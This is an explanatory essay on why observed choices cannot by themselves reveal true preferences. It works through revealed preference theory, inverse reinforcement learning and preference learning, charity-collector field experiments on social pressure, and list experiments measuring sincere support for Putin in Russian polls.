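# Inferring a person's true preferences from behaviour shaped by social pressure, and why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from rationality

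## How preferences are inferred from choices

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. An economist studies purchases to judge whether a tax would leave shoppers worse off. A chatbot company shows people two answers, asks which is better, and trains the chatbot on their replies. Both observe only the choices and infer the preferences from them.

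That reasoning requires an assumption about how people turn wants into actions, usually that they choose what they want most. But people often act from habit, make mistakes or yield to social pressure. Social pressure is a gain or loss that depends on what others will see or think, apart from how much the person wants the option itself. A man who orders salad in front of his colleagues may like salad, or he may want to be seen eating it. Watching him at more lunches with the same colleagues would not settle the question. This difficulty is general. In 2018, the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone, even if completely known, is compatible with any preferences.

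### Revealed preference

Economists had long explained choices by utility, which at first meant a quantity of pleasure. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without guesses about the mind, thereby "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences*, 2006).

Economists use the theory of revealed preference to infer what people prefer from what they choose. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain it with a shopper in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. If she bought basket x when she could have afforded basket y, she has revealed that she prefers x to y. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that she not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Suppose apples cost 1 euro and pears 2, and she buys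 two apples and four pears for 10 euros, when four apples and two pears would have cost 8. The next week the prices have swapped, and she buys four apples and two pears for 10 euros, although last week's basket would now cost 8. Her two purchases break the axiom because, if she has a fixed preference for one basket over the other, she bought the one she likes less in one of the two weeks.

The weak axiom compares baskets in pairs. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to exclude longer cycles, such as x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat applied a slightly relaxed form of Houthakker's test to finite lists of purchases. He showed that a list passes if and only if every basket can be given a number so that the shopper always bought a basket with the highest number she could afford. He excluded shoppers who are indifferent to everything, because their preferences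 fit any list.

Passing the test shows only that some ranking fits the shopper's purchases, not that the ranking reflects what she likes. A shopper who buys only what her neighbours approve of will pass as long as the neighbours are consistent. Economists call this sort of consistency "rational", but as the online chapter *Rationality* explains, they do not mean that people are reasonable or selfish.

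Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but some still hold that preferences are just patterns of choice. On their view, a person's choices cannot misrepresent her preferences, and there are no true preferences behind the choices to find. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so a person's choices can differ from her preferences.

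### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the consistency condition itself. He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple in it. She would like the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. With x for taking nothing and y and z for the apples, she chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}.

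The standard conditions rule out the guest's pattern of choices. One of them, property alpha, says that removing options a person did not choose should not change her choice. For example, a diner who prefers fish to chicken should not switch to chicken because the waiter mentions a vegetarian dish. The guest took apple y when apple z was also in the basket, so by property alpha she should still take y when z is gone, but she takes nothing. She also violates the weak axiom, because her choice from one basket reveals a preference for an apple over nothing and her choice from the other reveals the reverse.

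Anyone who knows the norm sees no conflict in her choices. An analyst who did not know it, and who saw only the basket with one apple, would record that she does not care for apples, which is a worse mistake than finding her inconsistent.

One repair is to describe the options more fully, so that "the last apple" and "an apple with another left in the basket" count as different options. A polite person can then prefer the second to nothing, and nothing to the first, without contradicting herself. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the plain descriptions and add the norm to the model. They pair each menu with the options the norm forbids, here the apple in the one-apple basket. The chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the others the norm allows. With one apple in the basket, taking nothing was the only permitted choice, so it is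 no evidence about whether she prefers an apple to nothing. With two, she took one, and a single ranking of apple above nothing fits both choices.

Both repairs require the analyst to learn about the norm from evidence other than the choices themselves. If an apple can count as a new option whenever the menu changes, no two choices can conflict and the weak axiom rules out nothing. Bossert and Suzumura's method can fail in the same way, because they don't restrict where the norms come from. If an analyst assumes that a norm forbade everything the person did not choose, then each option she chose was the only one permitted, and any ranking of the options fits her choices.

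Such a reversal can also have causes other than politeness. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts tea at a distant acquaintance's house, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea and cocaine, because he has learned something about the house from the longer menu. Similarly, the guest might suspect that a lone apple is bruised if the other guests had looked it over and passed it up. An analyst would conclude that she wanted the apple if he attributed her refusal to manners, but that she didn't want it if he attributed her refusal to a bruise.

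*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. One possible test is therefore to change who chooses. If a guest refuses the last apple but eats it happily when the host puts it on her plate, she probably objected to taking it rather than to the apple itself, although she might also have eaten it to avoid being rude to the host.

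### Reward functions, policies and planners

Much of what people do comes in sequences, where each step changes the options at the next. Computer scientists describe these sequences with a standard set of terms. A *state* is the situation a person is in, and an *action* is something she can do there. A *reward function* represents her preferences by giving each state and action a number for how much she wants it. A *policy* specifies what she does in every state, using probabilities where her action varies. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1.

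A *planner* is the process, with all its errors and biases, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. With R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy,

p(R) = π

An observer who watches a person for long enough learns their policy π, but to infer their reward function R, the observer must assume something about their planner p. Any planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy form a planner-reward pair, which is one possible explanation of the person's behaviour. At least two pairs fit the polite guest. She may want any apple she sees, while her planner applies a rule against taking the last one. Or her reward function may assign a negative value to taking the last apple, and her planner picks the best option. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so it does not reveal whether being polite is one of the things she wants.

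### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine finds a good policy by trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour in a sequence of decisions. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method is appealing because programmers often do not know what reward function to write down for a task such as cleaning a table, while people can easily demonstrate the task. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

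An engineer who wants a machine to copy good driving doesn't need the recovered numbers to match what the drivers wanted. But Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the numbers must match if the goal is to learn a person's real preferences. The choice of planner then matters a great deal.

Ng and Russell began by assuming that the agent is optimal, meaning that its policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards. The observer looks for reward functions under which the observed policy is the best available, but too many always fit to identify the true one. For example, if every action in every state earns zero reward, every policy is optimal, as with Afriat's indifferent shopper. The assumption of optimality is also easily violated. An optimal agent generally has one best action in each state, so a driver who takes the bridge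 on Monday and the tunnel on Tuesday in the same conditions is not optimal unless the two routes are exactly equally good.

The Boltzmann-rational agent, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used in 2007, makes room for such variation. She chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a in state s) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a))

Q*(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The noise parameter β sets how closely her choices follow these values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows her choices approach the optimal agent's, so a larger β means less noise. An observer who knows β can learn from her mistakes. If she takes the worse road one time in ten, he can calculate how much worse she finds it.

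There is something odd about this agent, who errs now but values each action as if she would never err again. Brian Ziebart's *maximum-entropy* agent plans with her own randomness in view. She maximises her expected rewards plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly she spreads her choices:

expected sum over time of γᵗ · (reward + α · entropy of her choice)

Here α is the weight of the bonus. Her choices again follow an exponential rule, but the value of reaching a later state now depends on all the actions available there, not just the best one. With α = 1, it is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the actions' values, which is always higher than the best action's value when there are several actions.

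The two kinds of agent behave differently when, for example, they choose between two equally pleasant paths, one leading to a single road and the other to a choice of two roads, each as good as the single one. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each path half the time. A maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 and no discounting values the choice of roads at an extra log 2, about 0.69, and so takes the forked path two thirds of the time. An observer who sees this and assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 will conclude that the agent prefers the forked path by 0.69, although its reward function contains no such preference. The observer's model is *misspecified*, meaning that it is wrong about how preferences lead to behaviour.

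Real people do not closely fit any of these planners. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites measured differences between human data and data generated by the planners. Some researchers have built more realistic planners, for agents who overweight the near future or avoid risk, and others try to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate doubt that any planner will ever match people exactly, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

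### Comparisons, and a choice that 88% of people make

When a person makes a single choice between two options and nothing follows from it, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy rules coincide. With β = 1 they reduce to a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. This is the usual formula in *preference learning*, the inference of a reward function from comparisons, in which a person says which of two options is better. It is easiest to use backwards. Divide the share who chose A by the share who chose B and take the natural logarithm. The result, the log-odds, equals r(A) − r(B).

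Suppose that 88% of people choose A over B in public. The ratio is 88 to 12, or about 7.3, and the log-odds are about 2. If β is 1 and nobody feels any social pressure, people like A more than B by 2. But there may well be pressure, and then

log-odds = β × (liking for A + social pressure towards A)

where the liking for A is r(A) − r(B), a negative number if people would rather have B. There are now three unknowns and one observed number. The table sets out some of the ways to fit it, with the share who would choose A in private, where the pressure is zero.

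| Explanation | β | Liking for A | Social pressure | A in public | A in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| People dislike A but yield to pressure | 1 | −1 | 3 | 88% | 27% |
| People dislike A and reliably choose what they want less | −1 | −2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

Someone with a negative β would be strange, but the public figure doesn't rule her out. Private choices are the obvious extra evidence. If 27% choose A when nobody can see, the log-odds of choosing A in private are about −1, and the only explanation in the table that fits is a dislike of 1 with a pressure of 3.

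The inference holds if liking and noise are the same in both settings. If people concentrate harder in private, so that β is 2 there and 1 in public, the same two percentages still imply that people dislike A, but by 0.5, with a pressure of 2.5. A change in liking is a bigger problem. If A is a song that is more fun in company, the fall from 88% in public to 27% in private may have nothing to do with what others think. The private choice must also be truly private, because people who suspect that the researcher will read their answers are still under pressure. The analyst must also assume that β is positive. People with a β of −1 who like A by 1, and feel a pressure of 3 against it, would produce the same percentages.

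Economists derived the same formula from *dynamic discrete choice* models, which assume that a person always picks the option that is best for her at that moment. Each option's value includes a temporary, private component that the researcher cannot observe. If these components follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities take the exponential form. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, once the scales match, such a model and the maximum-entropy model produce the same policy from the same reward function, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. The interpretations still differ, since an economist will usually suppose that the 12% who chose B wanted it that day, while the noisy-agent account implies that some of them chose it by mistake.

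### Ambiguities that leave the ranking alone

Even an observer with the right planner cannot fully determine the reward function. Some of the remaining ambiguity is in the units. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability the same, so the 88% fits a liking of 1 with β = 2 as well as a liking of 2 with β = 1. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

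A less obvious freedom, *potential shaping*, appears in sequences of decisions. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential. For a step from s to the next state s′, change the reward to

new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person now gains the potential of the state she enters and loses that of the state she leaves. For example, suppose a commuter's potentials are 0 for home, 5 for a café and 2 for the office, with no discounting. She gains 5 and then loses 3 if she stops at the café on her way to the office, and gains 2 if she goes straight there. Both routes gain 2 in total, so whichever was better before is still better. But anyone who read the new numbers step by step would think she likes the café very much.

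Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leave the action's average reward unchanged. With discounting, adding a constant to the reward is a special case of potential shaping. An observer who assumes the agent is optimal faces even more ambiguity, because seeing her choose A when B and C were available doesn't tell him how she ranks B against C.

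Computer scientists mostly treat reward functions that rank policies alike as equivalent, since a machine searching for the best policy will find the same one with any of them. Economists fix the numbers by convention, setting the scale of the reward's unobserved component to 1 and, following Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, giving one "anchor" action a known reward, often zero, in every state. The first approach suits what Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls a control culture, which aims to act in the world, and the second suits what he calls an inference culture, which aims to understand it.

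The anchor only sets the zero point of the scale in a single choice, but in a sequence of choices it is an assumption about what people want. An economist who sets the reward for staying put to zero everywhere assumes that the commuter does not prefer lingering in the café to lingering in the office. If she does, he recovers a shaped version of her reward function. It still ranks her policies correctly in the town where he collected the data, but it can mislead him once a new road changes where her actions lead. Observing the same people in several environments helps, as Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021, because fewer reward functions fit all the data.

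The competing explanations of the 88% differ by more than a choice of units or zero point, because a liking of 2 and a dislike of 1 rank A and B in opposite orders.

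## Charity collectors at the door: separating generosity from social pressure

A woman opens her front door to a student collecting for a children's hospital and gives him five dollars. She may care about the hospital or enjoy giving, or she may have no interest in the hospital and give because she hates saying no to someone's face. The gift fits either explanation, or any mixture of them. Comparing public and private choices would help, as it did with the 88% who chose A in public, but here the collector sees her choice, so there is no private one to compare.

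*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) examines how people behave when they know a collector is coming. People who want to give have a reason to be at home, while those who give only because they can't refuse have a reason to go out or not answer the door.

### Who opens the door

Between April and October 2008 the three economists sent collectors, mostly students, to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for La Rabida, a well-known local children's hospital, and others for a hurricane research centre in another state. As the economists expected, people preferred the hospital. When 255 residents chose which of five charities should receive a dollar, 147 picked the hospital and 7 the hurricane centre.

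Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, saying what time the collector would come. The rest found the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and collectors did not knock if the box was ticked. If people give because they like giving, a flyer should lead more of them to open the door, and the box should make no difference. If they give because of social pressure, a flyer should reduce both door opening and giving, and the box should reduce them further.

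The table combines the results for the two charities. Changes are in percentage points, adjusted for collector, day and town, hour, and house quality.

| Share of households that | No warning | Change with flyer | Change with flyer and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | −3.9 | −9.7 |
| Gave anything | 6.3% | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Gave $10 or less | 4.1% | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Gave more than $10 | 2.2% | +0.2 | 0.0 |

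With the plain flyer, fewer people answered the door, but gifts did not fall. This would make sense if some keen donors made sure to be in, some reluctant donors made sure to be out, and many people who would have refused anyway also stayed away. The box let households avoid the collector with almost no effort, and about one in ten ticked it. Small gifts then fell by nearly half, while larger ones did not change. Only one household that missed the collector gave by post or over the internet instead.

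The evidence that giving fell is weaker than the evidence that door opening fell. In the raw figures for the hospital, households with the box gave slightly more often than those without warning, 7.9% against 6.8%. The fall appears only after the adjustments, which are reasonable because the economists did not run every treatment on every date, and people gave less in the autumn as the financial crisis deepened. But the adjusted fall for the hospital alone is 2.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.3, so it could be chance. The result is clearer when the two charities are combined.

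### Putting a price on saying no

To measure the pressure in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues wrote down what a householder gains or loses when she meets the collector and gives g dollars:

utility = −g + a · log(Γ + g) − S · (10 − g)

The first term is the money she gives up. The second is her satisfaction from giving, where a measures how much she cares about the charity and Γ controls how quickly the satisfaction from each additional dollar declines. The third is social pressure, which applies only to gifts below $10, the median gift. It lowers her utility by S for each dollar she falls short, so by 10 · S if she refuses outright. If she is out, she gives nothing and feels no pressure.

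A householder who has read the flyer can also change her chance of opening the door from its usual level h₀ to some other level h, at a cost of (h − h₀)² / 2η. Small changes, such as going shopping an hour earlier, are cheap, and big ones are expensive. Her best choice is

h = h₀ + η · (utility of meeting the collector − utility of missing him)

so η measures how far an extra dollar of benefit moves her towards the door. If the flyer has a box, she can cut h to zero for nothing.

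Among households that had no warning, 41% opened the door, which gives h₀. To find η, the economists had to change a visit's value to the householder by a known amount, so they sent people to conduct surveys. They varied the payment ($0, $5 or $10) and the length (five or ten minutes), and announced many of the visits by flyer. In 2009, 38% of households opened the door after a flyer for an unpaid ten-minute survey, and 44% after one offering $10 for five minutes. From such differences they estimated that an extra dollar of benefit raises the chance of opening the door by 4 percentage points. The ticked boxes and door openings together imply that only a third of households had noticed and remembered the flyer.

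The larger gifts show how much people care about the charity. The model has no social pressure above $10, so a donor gives until another dollar brings her a dollar's worth of satisfaction, at a = Γ + g. Once Γ is known, the share of people who give at least $20 is the share whose a is at least Γ + 20. The number of small gifts and the extent to which keen donors make sure they are home both help to estimate Γ. The economists infer S from the doors that stay closed after a flyer and from the surplus of small gifts, especially the cluster at exactly $10.

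They put the cost of refusing the hospital at $3.75 and the cost of refusing the hurricane centre at $1.44. As a rough check on the hospital figure, someone who has read the flyer and expects to refuse should be 15 percentage points less likely to open the door, at 4 points per dollar. Since a third of households noticed the flyer, door opening should fall by up to 5 points. The full model predicts a fall of 4.5 points, partly offset by a 0.7-point rise from donors who made sure to be in. That gives a net fall of 3.8 points, compared with an observed fall of 4.0. Door opening fell almost as much for the hurricane centre, though the estimate is imprecise, so the lower estimated cost of refusing it probably comes mostly from the pattern of gifts.

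By these estimates, about three quarters of households do not care about either charity at all. The next table applies the hospital's estimates (S = 0.375, Γ = 10.6) to four imaginary householders.

| How much she cares (a) | Gift without pressure | Gift to the collector | Gain or loss from the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 |
| 10 | $0 | $5.40 | −$3.00 |
| 14 | $3.40 | $10 | −$0.70 |
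| 30 | $19.40 | $19.40 | +$11.80 |

The woman who gave five dollars could be the householder with a = 10, who cares a little about the hospital but would give nothing without pressure. About a quarter of the hospital's donors were like her. Nearly a quarter more were like the householder with a = 14, who wants to give something but gives more than she likes and would rather have been out. Only 52% of donors were glad the collector came.

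The average visit for the hospital, counting households where nobody answered, left residents $1.10 worse off. It raised 72 cents, or 24 cents after the collector's wages. The average visit for the hurricane centre left residents 44 cents worse off and raised less than the collector's wages. The hospital's visits hurt residents more because people found the hospital harder to refuse. These figures exclude the good that the charities did with the money.

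A version of the model without social pressure fits the data far worse, with squared errors more than four times as large, because nobody in it has a reason to tick the box. The exact cost of refusing is less certain, because it depends on how the economists assume generosity varies across the population. Two other reasonable assumptions put the cost of refusing the hospital at $2.42 and $5.00. The economists also cannot tell from the data how many people mildly dislike the hospital, because these people refuse and avoid the collector just as indifferent people do.

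DellaVigna and colleagues recommend the opt-out box as good for both householders and charities. In their model, it cuts the harm from a visit by the hospital's collector roughly in half, to 56 cents, and slightly raises the money collected. But in the experiment, the box reduced gifts by about 30 cents per household, a result at the edge of statistical significance, so the benefit to charities is doubtful.

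### What else a flyer may change

These prices are right only if a flyer does nothing but let people prepare for the visit or avoid it. But a flyer with an opt-out box might also make the charity look less worthy. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that a worse opinion of the charity should have reduced large gifts too. That reply is weaker than it looks, because people who barely wanted to give are the first to stop when their opinion drops slightly, and most of them would have given small sums. The box may also have suggested that declining was acceptable, which would have reduced the pressure the economists were trying to measure.

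Another possibility is that people like the charity but dislike callers, perhaps because they are busy or wary of strangers. The economists argue that such people would have sent a cheque after reading the flyer, and almost nobody did. Yet their estimated model fits the lack of cheques by assuming that people get no satisfaction from a gift sent by post. If that is true, a generous person who dislikes callers would not send a cheque either, so the missing cheques are not evidence against this explanation. The surveys give it some support, because the estimated cost of refusing a survey, $6.20, is higher than the cost of refusing either charity. Part of what the economists call social pressure may be a general dislike of dealing with strangers at the door.

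### Walking round to another entrance

The model also assumes that people know what they want and correctly predict how they will react to the collector. Under that assumption, a householder who hides is right to do so. But if she expects refusing to feel worse than it does, her avoidance measures her dread of refusing. Escaping that dread may be worth $3.75 to her even if refusing would have bothered her very little.

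In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) proposed a different account of why people avoid collectors. For four days in December 2009, they placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston. The bell ringers either rang without speaking or making eye contact, or looked at each shopper and asked for a gift. When only one entrance had a bell ringer, asking aloud raised the number of givers by 55% and the money collected by 69%, but also cut traffic through that entrance by about a third. Shoppers hardly avoided the silent bell ringers.

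The number of shoppers who avoided the bell ringers is an estimate, because the researchers overlooked a side door near the recycling area and did not count the people who used it. They inferred the number from the drop in shoppers at the main entrances, using only 16 periods of about an hour and a half each. In 2013 they counted again at the same hours without bell ringers. Traffic was steady, so the timing of the original counts is unlikely to explain the missing shoppers.

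Andreoni and colleagues compare the shoppers who walked round to people who avoid a chocolate cake because they know they will eat it. Being asked arouses sympathy, and a shopper who knows this can control her giving and her guilt by staying out of earshot. A purely selfish shopper would gain nothing from the detour. In the door-to-door model, by contrast, the people who hide care little or nothing about the charity. The same detour could therefore indicate either indifference or strong sympathy. The researchers accept that the pressure model can also explain their results if a spoken request creates more pressure than a bell.

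In the door-to-door model, the shopper makes no mistakes and counts social pressure as a drawback when she decides. In the other account, she makes a plan in the car park but is moved to depart from it at the door. The plan might reflect what she really wants, and the gift might be a lapse. Or the request might remind her of people she does care about, and she might take the detour to avoid thinking about them. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that if people like giving face to face but not when they read a flyer, the estimates describe their preferences when reading the flyer. More data on behaviour at doors would not show whether to trust those preferences or the ones people have face to face.

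Some evidence suggests that shoppers consider whether avoiding a collector is worth the detour. In *Fair Weather Avoidance* (2015), Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues repeated the experiment at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska, with men selling one-dollar badges for a little-known kidney charity. They also found significant avoidance, but less than in Boston. Avoidance was relatively high when the temperature was just above freezing and vanished at about −18°C. This pattern fits the explanation, although the cold may also have changed who came to the shop. The study was not an independent check, because all three researchers from the Boston study took part.

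Refusing was also far less unpleasant at the supermarket. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that the extra 70 feet of walking took 8 cents' worth of a shopper's time. A shopper who was undecided between the detour and the bell ringer must therefore have expected refusing to be about as bad as losing 8 cents, compared with $3.75 at the front door. Walking past a bell ringer is easier than turning someone away on one's doorstep, so an estimate from one setting is a poor guide to the other.

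### What people pay to be seen, or to stay hidden

A more direct method is to ask people to name a price. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, asked members of a YMCA gym what they would pay, at different levels of attendance, to have their attendance made public or kept private. In further experiments, participants did a task that earned money for charity and stated a price for each of 18 score ranges. Their answers affected whether the other participants saw their scores, and the rules made it best to answer honestly.

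In every experiment, people worked harder when others might see the result. Being seen benefited people who did well and hurt those who did badly. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the charity data, found two small coding errors and confirmed the conclusions. In the price curves he reproduced, a person who scored zero would pay about 73 cents to hide the score from strangers online, $3.33 in a laboratory at Berkeley and $5.08 in a classroom at Boston University.

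The score at which people switched from paying for privacy to paying for publicity also varied. Online it was about 540 points, well below the average of 808 people scored when nobody was watching. At Berkeley it was about 980, close to the average of 990. In the classroom it was roughly 1,480, far above the average of 816, so a typical student would have paid to stay hidden. Publicising scores would therefore have made most people online feel proud but most of the classroom students feel ashamed.

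Stated prices avoid the guesswork about closed doors, but they still require people to predict how they will feel. They also cast doubt on the main door-to-door model's assumption that every household has the same S. Fries fitted a separate curve to each participant and found that people differed substantially in how they valued recognition. DellaVigna and colleagues tried a version of their model in which some people feel neither generosity nor pressure. They estimated this group's share at 14%, and the estimated cost of refusing the hospital was almost unchanged, at $3.67.

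Shame may also depend on what other people do. If everyone's gym attendance became public and everyone went more often, a member who went twice a week might no longer look diligent. The price of shame measured in a small trial could then be wrong for a policy that covers everyone.

### Is the dislike of refusing a preference?

Suppose the woman at the door really would lose $3.75 by refusing. The model counts this loss in her welfare but not in its measure of how much she cares about the hospital. That is appropriate if the loss comes from the collector's disapproval. Her gift is then a mild case of preference falsification, which means stating in public a preference that differs from one's private one. But if she believes it is wrong to turn away a children's hospital, the loss comes from failing to live up to her own values, and it would be strange to call her gift insincere.

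People found it more unpleasant to refuse the hospital than the hurricane centre, perhaps because they felt guiltier about sick children, or perhaps because they expected the collector to think worse of them. The ticked boxes suggest that fear of disapproval is not the only reason, since ticking a box shows the collector, and possibly the neighbours, that the household doesn't want to be asked. Shoppers also made little effort to avoid the silent bell ringers, who could see who gave nothing. Having to say no seems to bother many people more than being known as someone who did not give.

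*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) argues that inferring welfare from choices runs into fundamental difficulties when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. The woman chooses between saying yes and giving the hospital five dollars, and saying no and keeping the money, so her choice may reflect how she feels about refusing as well as where she wants the money to go. As with Sen's guest and the last apple, it might help to change who chooses. If her husband had answered the door and given the five dollars, she would not have had to face refusing, and her reaction to the gift would be better evidence of whether she wanted the hospital to have the money, though she might still say she was pleased because she thought she ought to be.

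A charity deciding whether to send out collectors should count her discomfort whatever its source, because she suffers it either way. But the source matters when inferring how she would like her money spent. If she gave five dollars because she feared the student's disapproval, she gave the hospital more than she wanted it to have. If she gave out of a sense of duty that she accepts as her own, five dollars may be exactly what she wants to give.

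## Support for a ruler in opinion polls: what people say under pressure

A pollster visits a Russian householder and asks whether she supports Vladimir Putin's activities. Like the woman facing the charity collector, she may say yes because she means it or because she would rather not say no to a stranger. She may also be afraid of the state. In 2024, 85 to 87% of Russians told the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, that they approved of Putin, according to the news outlet IStories (2024). Any of them who privately oppose him are engaging in what the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification".

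### Why opposition can stay hidden

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran described a person as weighing three things when she chooses a public stance: the outcome she wants, the reputation she would gain or lose, and the value she places on speaking her mind. One person among millions hardly affects the outcome, so in practice she compares the other two. She opposes the ruler openly if she values speaking her mind at least as much as the reputation she would lose, and she would lose less when more people are already speaking out.

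Suppose that all ten people in a village privately oppose the ruler. A villager who speaks out alone faces a penalty of 10, which falls by 1 for each other villager who speaks out. The villagers value honesty at 10, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each speaks out if that value is at least as large as the penalty. The first speaks out. The second would face a penalty of 9 but values honesty at only 8, so she stays quiet, and so does everyone after her. A pollster therefore finds 90% support for a ruler whom all ten villagers oppose.

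Then a rise in bread prices makes the second villager a little angrier, and honesty becomes worth 9 to her, so she joins the first. The penalty for honesty is now 8 for the third villager, who joins them. That lowers it to 7 for the fourth, and so on until all ten are in the street, though nobody has changed sides. A pollster who had asked every day would have had no warning, because he would have got the same answers in a village where nine people liked the ruler.

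An observer who knows that people are under pressure to support a ruler should discount their statements of support. In *Moral Inversion*, Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026) study people who take turns endorsing one of two accounts of an event. A larger known reward for endorsing one account makes each endorsement of it weaker evidence, and each endorsement of the other account stronger evidence. Similarly, if all of a ruler's supporters and four in five of his opponents say they support him, a person's statement of support multiplies the odds that she means it by only 1.25. But to work this out, the observer needs to know what share of opponents claim to support the ruler, and he can't learn that from a direct poll.

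### Counting names without naming them

Political scientists try to measure the discount with a *list experiment*, which lets people express a view without revealing it to the interviewer. Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues ran several in Russia in 2015, with about 1,600 respondents in each round, and published the full results in 2017. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how they later repeated the work.

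In January 2015 they randomly split a national sample in two. One half saw a list of three politicians, the leaders of parties that mostly cooperated with the Kremlin. The other half saw the same three names and Putin's. Interviewers asked how many of the people on the list each respondent supported, but not which ones. Someone who answers "two" has not revealed whether Putin is one of them. Because chance decided who saw which list, the two halves should support the other three politicians equally, so the difference in their average counts estimates the share who support Putin:

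average with Putin − average without Putin = 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

The estimate is therefore 81%, compared with 86% when interviewers asked directly. The 2015 estimates ranged from 79 to 81% across two rounds and two kinds of list, and the researchers concluded that most of Putin's support was sincere.

The subtraction is valid only if people count honestly and if adding Putin's name does not change how they count the others. People who support nobody on the list might say "one" to be safe, because answering "zero" would reveal that they do not support Putin. The researchers' PONARS Eurasia policy memo, *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, calculates the worst case. In January 2015, 37% of those who saw Putin listed with current politicians answered "one". If all of them were lying, his support would have been only 44%. But that would mean nobody supported only Putin, and many Russians say they like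 him and no other politician.

The method is also less precise than asking directly, because people's opinions of the other three politicians add random variation to the counts. The 95% confidence interval for the January estimate runs from 70 to 91%, compared with 85 to 88% for the direct question.

### Politicians nobody fears

The other assumption caused more trouble. People tend to undercount when they answer from a list, and they miss more when the list is longer. Suppose this lowers the average count by p for each name on the list. The count then falls by 3p on the short list of three names and by 4p on the long list of four, so the difference between them is too low by p. Researchers call this *artificial deflation*, and its effect looks the same as that of fear, since both make the list estimate lower than the direct one. In March 2015, people who saw the short list of current politicians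 supported an average of 1.28 of the three when asked about each separately, but counted only 1.13 from the list. That is a loss of 0.05 per name, enough to explain five points of the eight-point gap between the direct and list estimates for Putin in that round.

Frye and colleagues therefore ran placebo experiments, replacing Putin with a politician Russians have no reason to fear. Support for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, was 60% in the direct question but 51% in the list. When they tested a harmless fact instead, whether the respondent was over 55, both methods gave about 28%. The gap may be specific to lists of politicians.

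The researchers repeated the experiments from late 2020, again with about 1,600 people in each round. The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals where reported. Where there are two list estimates, they come from different lists.

| Politician and date | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% (85–88) | 81% (70–91); 79% (69–89) |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% |
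| Putin, March 2021 | 63% (61–66) | 40% (30–50); 44% (36–53) |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% (54–59) | 34% (25–44) |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% (58–63) | 39% (30–47) |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% (28–33) | 18% (10–26) |
| Navalny, February 2021 | 20% (18–22) | 21% (12–31); 15% (8–23) |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% (82–86) | 63% (54–72); 55% (46–64) |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% (52–57) | 40% (32–49); 23% (14–33) |

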